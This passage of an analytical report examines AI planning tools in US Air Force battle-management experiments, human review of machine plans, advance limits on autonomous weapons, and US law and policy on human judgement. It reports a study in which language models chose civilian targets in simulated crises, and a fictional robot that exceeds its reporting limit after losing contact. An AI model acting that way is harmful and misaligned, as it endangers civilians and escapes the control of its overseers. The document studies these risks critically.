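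| MASH, May 2026: all three steps | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | No figures yet |

DASH 1 comes closest to a fair comparison between people alone and a mixed team. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that crews first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then did a similar one with the new software and produced about three times as many valid solutions. But every crew used the software second, after a round of practice. The Air Force could have measured the effect of practice by having half the crews start with the software.

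Two official accounts of DASH 2 differ in tone and partly in substance. Henley wrote in a press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software was as accurate as people and generated 30 times as many options. Days later Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the programme, told reporters that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". As an example, he told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud over the target.

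Both accounts of the accuracy could be right, because people also make bad plans, and software can be wrong quite often without being worse than they are. Henley's press release mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time and would have been valid more than 90% of the time with a single adjustment. The counts are harder to reconcile, because ten options is about three times as many as three, not 30 times. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divided the number of options by the time taken and got a 400-fold difference in speed. It also pointed out that subtle errors like the infrared one take more expertise to catch than obvious ones.

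### The 97% result

DASH 3 produced the figures that most favour the machines. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48% were "viable and tactically valid", while the best tool scored 97%. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, said the software was up to 90% faster and took less than a minute. Those two figures do not quite match, because cutting 19 minutes to one saves about 95% of the time.

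The comparison put the people at a disadvantage. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), that the organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, electronic warfare and other unfamiliar subjects. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. The people forgot some of it, while the company behind the best tool had converted all the data beforehand into a form its software could use. A staff that had spent years on such problems would presumably have scored above 48%.

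But a real war might also bring unfamiliar problems, missing specialists and very little time. If so, the test was a fairly realistic measure of what a commander would get from a tired staff, even though it was an unfair measure of human skill. Software that can supply any missile's range when the staff have forgotten it is useful, even if a rested expert could do the same.

Another problem is that 97% was the best score among several tools. If seven tools each produced viable plans 85% of the time and each submitted 30 plans, the best would score about 93% on average by luck alone. The Air Force could correct for this by testing the winner again on new problems. It also graded the plans itself, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains exactly what made a plan viable.

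DASH 3 also did little to test the weakness Claude had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, for example by closing an airfield. The best tool's 97% score is therefore weak evidence that it would detect a cloud over the target, though it may have handled weather well.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. MASH tested how well three of the steps work together. A captain who took part said a crew could finish five or six tasks with the software in the time one had taken a week earlier (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The crew had also had a week to practise. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way.

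Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the next round, in July 2026, used changing rules of engagement, and that Ohlund said the series was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These changes make the experiments more relevant to real command, but they also make a score like 97% harder to define, because experts may disagree about which plans are good.

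None of these results comes from a war. Experience in the 2026 war with Iran could in principle be more persuasive, but it would be harder to interpret. To judge planning software by it, one would need to know how many of the software's proposals officers rejected, how many bad ones they accepted, and what a staff without the software would have chosen. One could not infer any of this from the number of targets struck or hours saved.

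### Plans that work but break the law

An attack can hit its target with the right weapon and still be unlawful, for example if the target is a hospital. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how language models choose targets when they act for countries in a simulated conflict. The study ran 90 crises of several turns each, set in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. Drinkall measured how often the models chose civilian targets and "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and an army. The study also recorded the average and maximum simulated casualty value of the strikes, to show how much harm to civilians a model would accept.

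All three models chose some civilian targets, which violates the legal duty to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. Breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. The average casualty value was 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the models, it rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so staff who checked only a model's first few recommendations could judge it too favourably.

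Drinkall used off-the-shelf models and warns that the results do not predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The models are also well behind today's, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The study compares models with one another, not with officers, so it can't show that people would have chosen fewer civilian targets. It does show that the choice of model can make a large difference to civilians, and that this difference might not be reflected in a score for tactical validity alone.

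### Is a mixed team always best?

Military officials usually answer such worries by keeping a person in charge of the final decision. They hope a mixed team will combine the software's speed and memory with the person's judgement. But none of the published DASH results compares people alone, software alone and a mixed team on the same problems. DASH 1 compared people with a mixed team, while the main figures from DASH 2 and DASH 3 compare people with software.

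A simple calculation shows when a reviewer would help. Suppose a share p of the software's plans are viable. The reviewer catches a share c of the bad plans and wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones, and each replacement plan has a chance h of being viable. Reviewing increases the number of viable plans when

(1 − p)·c·h > p·f·(1 − h)

The left side is the share of plans that the reviewer repairs, and the right side is the share that the reviewer spoils. Suppose the reviewer catches half of the bad plans, rejects 5% of the good ones and writes replacements that are viable 48% of the time, like the people's plans in DASH 3. Reviewing 100 plans then raises the number of viable ones from 70 to about 75 if the tool is right 70% of the time, but lowers it from 97 to about 95 if the tool is right 97% of the time. Reviewing stops helping once the tool is right about 90% of the time, and a reviewer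 who approves everything only adds delay, as with weapons.

The result depends heavily on what replaces a rejected plan. If the reviewer takes the software's next option instead of writing a new plan, and that option also has a 97% chance of being viable, reviewing raises the number of viable plans from 97 to about 98. This works only if the next option does not share the first one's error, and software that ignores cloud will probably ignore it in all ten options.

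The calculation also counts all bad plans equally, but some would do far more harm than others, and this is the strongest argument for a human reviewer. Stopping one strike on a hospital may be worth losing two good plans in a hundred. A person might also know something that nobody entered into the software, such as that a ceasefire begins in an hour. But the reviewer has to catch those particular errors, and people under time pressure often defer to a machine's advice. They can also trust the machine too little. The War Zone mentions a pilot in an earlier DARPA test who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he thought it would be dangerous.

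### A simulated team

Some researchers hope that people and software can learn when to rely on each other. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a mathematical model of this. It tracks six quantities: the person's expertise, the software's competence, their shared understanding of the situation (S), the person's trust in the software (T), the authority the person delegates to it, and the person's mental workload. Delegated authority changes at the rate

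0.45·T + 0.35·S − 0.25·σ

where σ is the uncertainty of the surroundings. The example is an imaginary cyberattack that would switch off air defences in a coastal city for an hour but might also cut hospital data links. The person and the software have an hour to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. With the starting values of T = 0.40, S = 0.25 and σ = 0.35, the rate is 0.18, so the software gains authority at first. The last two terms cancel exactly, which means that authority keeps rising as long as trust stays above zero and shared understanding does not fall.

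In the simulation, expertise, competence and trust all grew during the first half hour. Trust then collapsed, and the person quickly withdrew the software's authority. The balance between military advantage and civilian harm was favourable for only 44% of the hour, so the attack would have to be delayed, changed or called off.

Maathuis and Cools wrote expected behaviour, such as withdrawing authority under uncertainty, into the model's equations, so they claim too much when they conclude that the model is effective because it reproduces that behaviour. No officer or AI system took part, so the 44% follows from the chosen numbers and does not measure any team's performance. The model does raise a possibility worth testing with real crews, that trust can fall faster than a team can rearrange its work. If so, a staff might suddenly take back a task when it has no time left to do it by hand.

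### When checking is the slowest step

Comparing the software's eight seconds with the staff's 16 minutes leaves out the time it takes to check the software's options. People who write three plans in 16 minutes presumably do much of the checking as they write. If a staff has to read all ten of the software's options and spends more than about 95 seconds on each, the staff and software together are slower than people alone. At two minutes each, they take just over 20 minutes.

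The more options a machine produces, the longer a person needs to check them. Henley's press release on DASH 2 reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At 95 seconds per option, one person would need nearly eight hours to check the solutions to a single problem.

The experiments show signs of this limit. In DASH 2, software alone produced options about 120 times faster than people, but crews working with software became only about seven times faster in DASH 1 and five or six times faster in MASH. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. It fits the idea that once the software is fast enough, people take up most of the remaining time, so making the software another ten times faster would barely help.

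A staff could check only the three options the software ranks highest. At two minutes each, this takes about six minutes, much less than 16. But the staff then relies on the ranking and may never see a better plan in fourth place. That is probably acceptable when the top options differ only in fuel or timing. It is riskier when they differ in how many civilians live near the target, unless the ranking accounts for this.

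A separate program could also do part of the checking by rejecting any plan that exceeds an aircraft's range or sends an infrared weapon through cloud, leaving people to judge what depends on context. But if that program takes its weather data from the planner, it will miss mistakes caused by errors in that data.

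## Can people exercise their judgement before the machine acts?

Commanders may have no time to check a machine's choices during a fight, but they may have days beforehand to decide what it can attack, where and for how long. They could then let it react at full speed within those limits. Aegis crews already do something similar when they write engagement rules before a deployment. Several officers and researchers now want armies to rely mainly on such advance decisions wherever jamming or the speed of combat makes it impractical to approve each shot.

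Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, makes an especially broad version of the case. Deveraux argues that a trained and certified staff that has planned a lawful attack has already exercised enough judgement to launch an autonomous weapon. On this view, a person is always in the loop because people design every weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. But this definition of the loop is too broad, because it puts every weapon under human control, including the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Whether planning amounts to human judgement must depend on how much the planners decided.

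### Limits on targets, time and place

The simplest way to decide in advance is to list the permitted targets. An army could let a machine attack air-defence radars and tracked vehicles, but not people or wheeled vehicles, which are easier to confuse with civilians and civilian vehicles. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, expects autonomous targeting to stay confined to cases like these, where military and civilian objects are easy to tell apart. Deveraux worries that such a short list would waste much of the weapon's value, and would rather forbid particular actions and leave the rest to commanders. The two approaches differ most when a machine encounters an object nobody thought of, which only a list of permitted targets would protect.

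Planners can also limit where and when a machine may attack. Deveraux proposes a checklist that covers flight paths, engagement areas and how long the machine may operate without human contact. The Pentagon's directive already requires autonomous weapons to finish their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do this must get new guidance from a person. If it can't get any, it must return to base or destroy itself.

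Armies have long used such limits. Around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces divided the map into squares about 30 nautical miles on a side, called kill boxes, according to a Department of Defense account. While a box was "open", aircraft could attack targets in it, and ground forces kept their shells and rockets below an agreed altitude. A no-fire area instead bans fire into a place such as a hospital compound. But kill boxes mainly kept aircraft and shells apart, and pilots still had to identify what they attacked. If a machine may choose its own targets inside the box, the people who draw the box take on a new responsibility.

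### A veto written in software

Around 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built an early software version of this idea. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. Arkin compares an armed robot to a soldier, who may use lethal force only in support of an assigned mission. The governor sat between the software that proposed an attack and the controls that would carry it out. It let an attack proceed only if all of these conditions held:

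1. The robot had recognised the target with enough certainty.
2. No prohibition applied. The laws of war stayed in the program permanently, while staff added rules for each mission.
3. At least one mission rule required the attack.
4. The program could find a weapon and a release point whose expected harm to civilians was acceptable, given the target's military importance on a five-point scale.

A companion program explained to the operator beforehand what they would be responsible for, and required them to accept it.

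The researchers tested the governor only in simulation. In one test, enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as protected cultural sites. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It had started with the most effective weapon and stopped searching once the expected harm was acceptable, so it never compared the bomb with a small missile. The missile endangered a far smaller area but had only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. The programmers had in effect chosen between the two weapons when they fixed the order of the search.

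The design also assumed that the robot could recognise targets accurately. If it mistook a bus for a troop carrier, every later check would use the wrong label. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that the system would send a message to military lawyers for review. He hoped this would discourage illegal attacks, but he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the system. The Air Force's uncrewed escort jets now follow a related approach that Small Wars Journal describes as "compliance by design", with legal and operational limits in the software from the start.

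### Orders modelled on a patient's wishes

A longer document could cover more circumstances than a list of prohibitions. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents patients use to refuse treatments in advance in case they become too ill to decide. A commander would first work through possible events in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. Simulation can slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds and speed up an undersea patrol that lasts for weeks, so that people can follow and judge both.

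The commander signs a directive that describes the machine, the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. The directive also divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander. More senior commanders must understand its main points and accept ultimate responsibility. While out of contact, the machine records its actions and surroundings, and it provides the record when contact returns.

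The medical precedent is discouraging. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every combination of events. Devitt replies that an army can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine cannot change its mind about the agreement. The first point is good, but the second may count against the proposal. When a patient's directive doesn't fit the situation, a doctor or relative at the bedside can interpret it, but nobody can do this for a drone that is out of contact. Patients also sign only for themselves, while a commander signs on behalf of an army, without the agreement of the people whom the machine may kill.

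### Command instead of control

Knowing the purpose of an order helps human subordinates cope with unforeseen events. A lieutenant who knows that a column must cross a bridge at dawn can look for another approach if the first is mined. This idea underlies mission command, which the Prussian army developed about 150 years ago. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to direct robots in the same way. They define "meaningful human control" as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and would replace it with "meaningful human command", in which the machine acts alone within the commander's intent. They argue that constant oversight needs a radio link that an enemy can attack and gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that armies already assign responsibility through command.

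Their main example is fictional and involves no weapon. A ground robot has to take an unconscious soldier to surgery:

1. The commander tells the robot in ordinary speech what it must achieve, with priorities and limits.
2. The robot offers three routes. One is fast but exposed, one is partly covered, and one is well hidden but slow and steep.
3. The commander picks the partly covered route and puts concealment before speed. The robot must report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and must send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time.
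4. The robot repeats the order back and sets off. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%. It can decide this alone, and it informs the commander.
5. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The robot sends a message, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message partway through and approves.

The commander decides the purpose, the acceptable risk and what the robot must report. The robot decides how to drive, and keeps a log that people can check afterwards.

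Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, the kind an army expects of a good soldier. But it means that the 5% limit lapsed as soon as the robot lost contact, when nobody could enforce it. Letting the limit lapse is probably right for an ambulance, since waiting at the tree could kill the patient, but it would be dangerous in an armed robot. A machine with orders to ask before attacking anything except tanks might lose its link and attack a truck because doing so seemed to serve the commander's purpose. The Pentagon's rule that a weapon without guidance must return or destroy itself would forbid this.

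Researchers have also not shown that robots can understand the purpose of an order. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker judged that machines could only partly meet mission command's requirements for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four ratings to "yes", two with qualifications, but they rely heavily on a story they wrote themselves. They concede that researchers have neither measured nor defined what a machine understands. They also warn that soldiers could easily misread a robot. If a supply vehicle kept following the platoon sergeant, soldiers might think it had grown attached to the sergeant, when a quirk of its training had made it favour a familiar beacon. A robot could likewise seem to understand the purpose of an order until a situation arose in which the order's wording and purpose conflicted.

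### Permissions that follow the map

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, proposes limits that do not loosen when the link fails. Writing for the Lieber Institute, he argues that a single set of rules per drone is too crude. One flight may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy territory. Rules strict enough for the village would waste most of the drone's abilities over the empty land, and jamming may prevent anyone from changing the rules on the way. He would therefore tie the rules to places and times:

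1. Testers certify how reliably each type of drone carries out a given "program", meaning its permitted targets, its rules for attacking them and its level of autonomy.
2. Staff divide the area into cells and classify the risk in each, using intelligence about civilians and friendly troops.
3. The commander sets the most autonomy that each cell allows, the rating a drone needs to use it, and the hours when it applies.
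4. The crew load the map before launch, and the drone changes programs by itself as it crosses a boundary or reaches a set time.
5. When a time window expires, the drone drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new permission.

Every boundary has an author, a rating, a time stamp and an expiry. After a wrongful attack, investigators could ask whether the staff had classified the cell correctly, whether the drone's rating was justified, and whether the permission suited the operation.

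Suppose a crew launches a drone at 14:00. It flies at 25 metres a second, and jamming soon cuts off its radio link and GPS. It crosses 3 km of ground around a friendly platoon and a village 2 km across, and at 14:03:20 it reaches an empty field 6 km square. Carey gives no figures, so these numbers and the ratings in the table are illustrative.

| Cell | Rating needed to attack without approval | What a drone rated 2 may do |
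|---|---|---|
| Friendly position | No rating is high enough | Fly over it, but not attack |
| Village | 4 | Attack only if a person approves, so not while the link is down |
| Empty field, 14:00 to 14:20 | 2 | Find and attack tracked armoured vehicles |

Without GPS, the drone must estimate its position from its own motion. If the error can grow to 1% of the distance flown, the drone may be 50 m off when it reaches the field. By 14:13:20 it has flown 20 km, mostly searching back and forth, and may be 200 m off. It could then attack a vehicle in the village that its computer wrongly places in the field. To prevent this, the drone should attack only targets further inside the boundary than its possible error. A 200 m margin leaves 87% of this field usable, but only 36% of a field 1 km square. The margin has to apply to the target's position as well as the drone's, because a drone over the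 field can detect and reach a truck in the village.

Carey would not certify a drone to act alone in a cell if its possible error exceeds the cell's limit. If this field's limit is 200 m, the drone loses permission to act alone at 14:13:20, almost seven minutes before the window closes. Stored terrain images, like those found on the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, could let it keep that permission longer.

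The closing time also needs a precise definition. Suppose the drone still has its permission and locks on to a tank 500 m away at 14:19:50. It needs 20 seconds to reach the tank, so it would hit ten seconds after the window closes at 14:20. If the window applies to impacts rather than lock-ons, the drone must not start an attack from that range after 14:19:40. At 14:20 it reverts to its most restrictive mode, and it has to leave because nobody can send it a new permission.

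### When the map is wrong

Civilians may walk into the field after the staff have classified it as empty. If someone enters at random once every five hours on average, the chance that anyone enters during a 20-minute window is about 6%. For a six-hour window, it is about 70%. But people do not really arrive at random. Villagers may all flee across the field when shelling starts, which could be when the commander has opened it. Short windows reduce the risk, and so does restricting the drone to tracked vehicles, although some farm tractors also run on tracks.

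Staff could redraw the map more often, but then someone has to check it. A 20 km by 20 km area has 400 cells if each is 1 km wide, and one person spending two minutes on each would need more than 13 hours to review them. With 5 km cells there are only 16, which take about half an hour, but one cell may then contain both a village and a field. Carey expects software to become better than people at classifying cells in real time, and would welcome maps drafted by software as long as people make the final designations. This would bring back the problem of people approving a machine's work faster than they can check it.

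Wrong intelligence is worse than a pilot's mistake in one respect, because an error on the map affects every drone that enters the cell. Observers aboard the Gettysburg wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Staff who wrongly believe that a platoon has moved away could similarly open its position to attack. Carey correctly replies that staffs already produce and use this kind of intelligence, which artillery also depends on. But a pilot with a working video link might notice that the soldiers are not wearing enemy uniforms, while a drone that attacks by itself would need a separate check, such as a radio beacon that friendly troops carry.

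The ratings may also be unreliable. Carey admits that they guarantee nothing, and the methods for producing them are immature. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that engineers can trace the if-then rules in systems such as Aegis and Patriot, while learned software is less predictable outside its training conditions. Even 3,000 realistic trials without a wrong attack would show with only about 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, and only in similar conditions.

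DARPA (2024) has awarded seven contracts for ways to measure whether autonomous weapons are ready for ethically difficult missions. Under this programme, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe "Autonomous Readiness Levels" in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. These could become the kind of rating Carey needs. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it just meets the legal minimum, and higher scores mean it exceeds that minimum. The score combines the difficulty of the mission, the machine's capabilities and its behaviour in many simulated variations. The method is still under development.

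A sound rating can still lose its value if commanders gradually relax the map. When tanks are escaping through a cell that requires human approval, the commander has a strong reason to reclassify the cell. Deveraux wants brigades or even battalions to authorise the less controversial autonomous weapons, because a weapon that only the highest commanders can release would be of little tactical use. That moves the decision closer to people who know the ground, but they are also under the most pressure. Pressure can also come from above. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 called for "eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the use of AI. An impatient official could easily see certification as one of those barriers. A signed and dated map makes each relaxation visible, but this restrains commanders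 only if someone outside their unit regularly reads the records.

An enemy who learns the map can exploit it. Tanks could shelter in the village, which would endanger the people who live there, or cross the field at 14:21. Fake GPS signals could make a drone over the village calculate that it was over the field, and a drone that ignores GPS drifts more. Commanders can change the boundaries often, encrypt them and load only the cells on the drone's route, though an enemy may still work them out by watching where attacks stop. No-fire areas already offer this kind of shelter. Tanks in the village might not be safe from attack, because a commander could still send in a drone that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable.

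Older weapons share many of these problems, but not to the same degree:

| Problem | Artillery shell | Landmine | Drone that searches a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians arrive after the decision | For the shell's flight, often under a minute | For months or years, unless the mine disables itself | Until the window closes |
| Intelligence about the area is wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The weapon mistakes one object for another | No, it flies to set coordinates | Yes, anything that triggers it | Yes |
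| The enemy learns the limits | Can shelter in no-fire areas | Can go round or clear the minefield | Can shelter in restricted cells or wait |

A well-made map would therefore make a drone considerably safer than an old minefield. The comparison with artillery is less favourable, because a gunner has to predict what will be at one place in the next minute or so, while the people who open a cell have to predict what a machine will find in a large area over a much longer time.

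### Is it a decision about the people harmed?

Carey answers that the law's main protections for civilians depend largely on judgements about a place, such as where civilians are and what an attack there would risk. A commander who studies a cell carefully may judge this better than an operator with five seconds to approve a shot. Artillery officers also kill people they have never seen, and few would say the officers made no decision about those people.

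How closely the two cases match depends on how much the staff know about the area. In 2018 the United States compared using an autonomous weapon that could operate only within an enemy headquarters complex to shelling the complex. In that example, the staff have already decided that the complex itself is a target. If the weapon is sent to an empty field, the field is not a target, and the commander has authorised attacks on anything that turns up there and fits a description.

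American weapons have covered much of the range between these cases. Deveraux describes an artillery shell that released two submunitions, which each scanned a circle about 150 m across and fired at any vehicle they detected. The 6 km field in the example has about 2,000 times the area of that circle. US forces destroyed nearly 50 vehicles with these shells in Iraq in 2003. The Pentagon also developed a small flying munition to search a wide area for targets, but never fielded it. Its leaders worried that the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with larger search areas or longer missions.

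Planners also have to decide in advance how much harm to bystanders an attack may cause. *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023) suggests using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or having commanders make this judgement beforehand for particular targets. It also suggests giving each type of military equipment a "price tag", a fixed amount of acceptable harm, much like the scale in Arkin's governor. The price tag is the least specific option. It would allow the same harm for a tank about to break through a defensive line as for an identical tank waiting for repairs, although destroying the first could justify far more risk to bystanders.

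In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) makes the more basic objection that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can complete it when launching a weapon that has yet to find its target. The ICRC disagrees and says operators must complete it before launch. If Sari is right, an advance judgement can be part of verification, but something must still check the particular target when the machine finds it.

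The commander has most clearly made a decision about the crew of a tank in the field, because the order describes them accurately and the commander could explain why it covered them. With a farmer on a tracked tractor, the commander accepted a risk that someone like the farmer would die but never judged that the farmer should. The same is true of a civilian whom a shell hits by accident.

Commanders could test how much control an order gives them over an attack by writing down, before launch, everything that would make them call it off. For an attack on a tank in an empty field within the next 20 minutes, the list might include only nearby civilians, friendly troops and a crew trying to surrender. A drone that can recognise tanks but none of these would attack in cases where its commander would have stopped it.

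## What do law and policy require of human judgement?

A commander who lists the reasons for calling off an attack is doing part of what the laws of war require. These laws cover every attack, whether a soldier fires a rifle or a drone picks its own target. Their fullest statement is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its core rules on attacks as customary law.

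### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The rule of distinction allows an army to attack fighters, military objectives and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, but not other civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank nearly always qualifies, but a school qualifies only while an army is using it, so the attacker needs current information. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was reportedly labelled a military facility in outdated data. A person's approval does little to prevent such a mistake if the person relies on the same data.

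Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for this comparison, and both the expected harm and the advantage can change within minutes. An army may lawfully destroy an ammunition truck on an empty road, but perhaps not ten minutes later, when the truck is passing a queue outside a bakery. The attack could become lawful again if the truck is about to resupply guns shelling a town. A machine might count the people in the queue quite well, but it would also need to know how much the truck matters to the battle at that moment.

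The duties of precaution apply before and during an attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty deals most directly with changing situations, but it has limits, since nobody can recall an artillery shell and armies fire shells lawfully every day. The case is harder when an army has a choice of weapons. If a fibre-optic drone would destroy the target just as well and would probably spare more civilians, the duty to choose weapons carefully seems to favour it over a drone that searches for targets on its own.

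No treaty yet requires a person to approve each engagement. All three rules require judgement, but they do not specify how long before impact a person may make it, so Sari and the ICRC can disagree about verifying targets at launch.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy goes further than the treaties in some respects. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the directive is meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, so it is closer to a safety standard than a ban.

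American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on them requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A person may assess an area, decide to launch, and leave the weapon to find its own targets. The directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. A Pentagon official told NOTUS in 2026 that, according to the directive, people have always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

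The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The US government said in 2018 that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and every kind of warfare. This lets one rule cover both a ship's gun and a drone over a town, but makes it hard to show that a particular weapon breaks the rule. Allies use similar language. British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO policy for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website.

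The directive divides weapons into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous, which roughly match a human in, on and out of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security shows that the limits of this category are unclear. Suppose a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. A tank driving at 30 km/h could be 10 km away by then, so the drones might have to search about 300 square kilometres. If they attack any tank they find there, the swarm has arguably changed from a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one during the flight, with no change to its software.

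Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before an armed service fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research at the first and the head of acquisition at the second. Supervised guns that defend crewed ships and bases against urgent attack are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for any weapon in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed robots.

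Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. If the weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, they must test it again.

These rules are demanding on paper, but outsiders can't tell how often a review has stopped a weapon. The Pentagon refused to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had been reviewed. Congress receives more information. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) lists three recent duties in the annual defence laws. The Pentagon must inform the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and give written notice of any waiver, with the reasons for it and its expected duration.

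### The revision that was due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until about 3 September 2026 to revise the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Read literally, this requirement rules out a drone that has lost its link, since nobody can monitor or correct it. The revised directive would have to make an exception for such weapons or accept limits set before launch as a form of control.

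The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, three months after the deadline. Congress might know of a revision that the public does not, because the Pentagon must report changes to the committees.

Within a week of the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defence secretary in a letter that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also argued that American forces depend on bases and overflight rights in other countries, which a host government might withdraw after an accident. An enemy would then have a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. About a week later, he told NOTUS that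 he had received no reply.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliable weapons. That is reasonable, since faulty weapons often endanger soldiers first. But the Army presumably wanted Patriot to be reliable too, and Patriot crews still shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

### What Congress might add

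The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main provisions on autonomous weapons:

- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or terminate its operation, with fail-safes that allow manual control.
- The weapon must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
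- The existing senior review would become law, and the Pentagon's operational test office would check weapons under realistic conditions.
- A central database would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody could use AI or autonomy to make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it aims both to regulate autonomous weapons and to encourage them. Its testing requirements may be hard to meet, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds. The database could be the most useful provision. Investigators studied Patriot's errors after people had died, and reports of near misses might reveal similar faults earlier.

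The House committee's version would extend the directive to software that plans missions and selects targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The current directive leaves out such software because it is not a weapon, and CSIS wants a similar change.

None of these provisions had become law by 8 December 2026. The House and the Senate released versions of the bill that day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the versions still differed.

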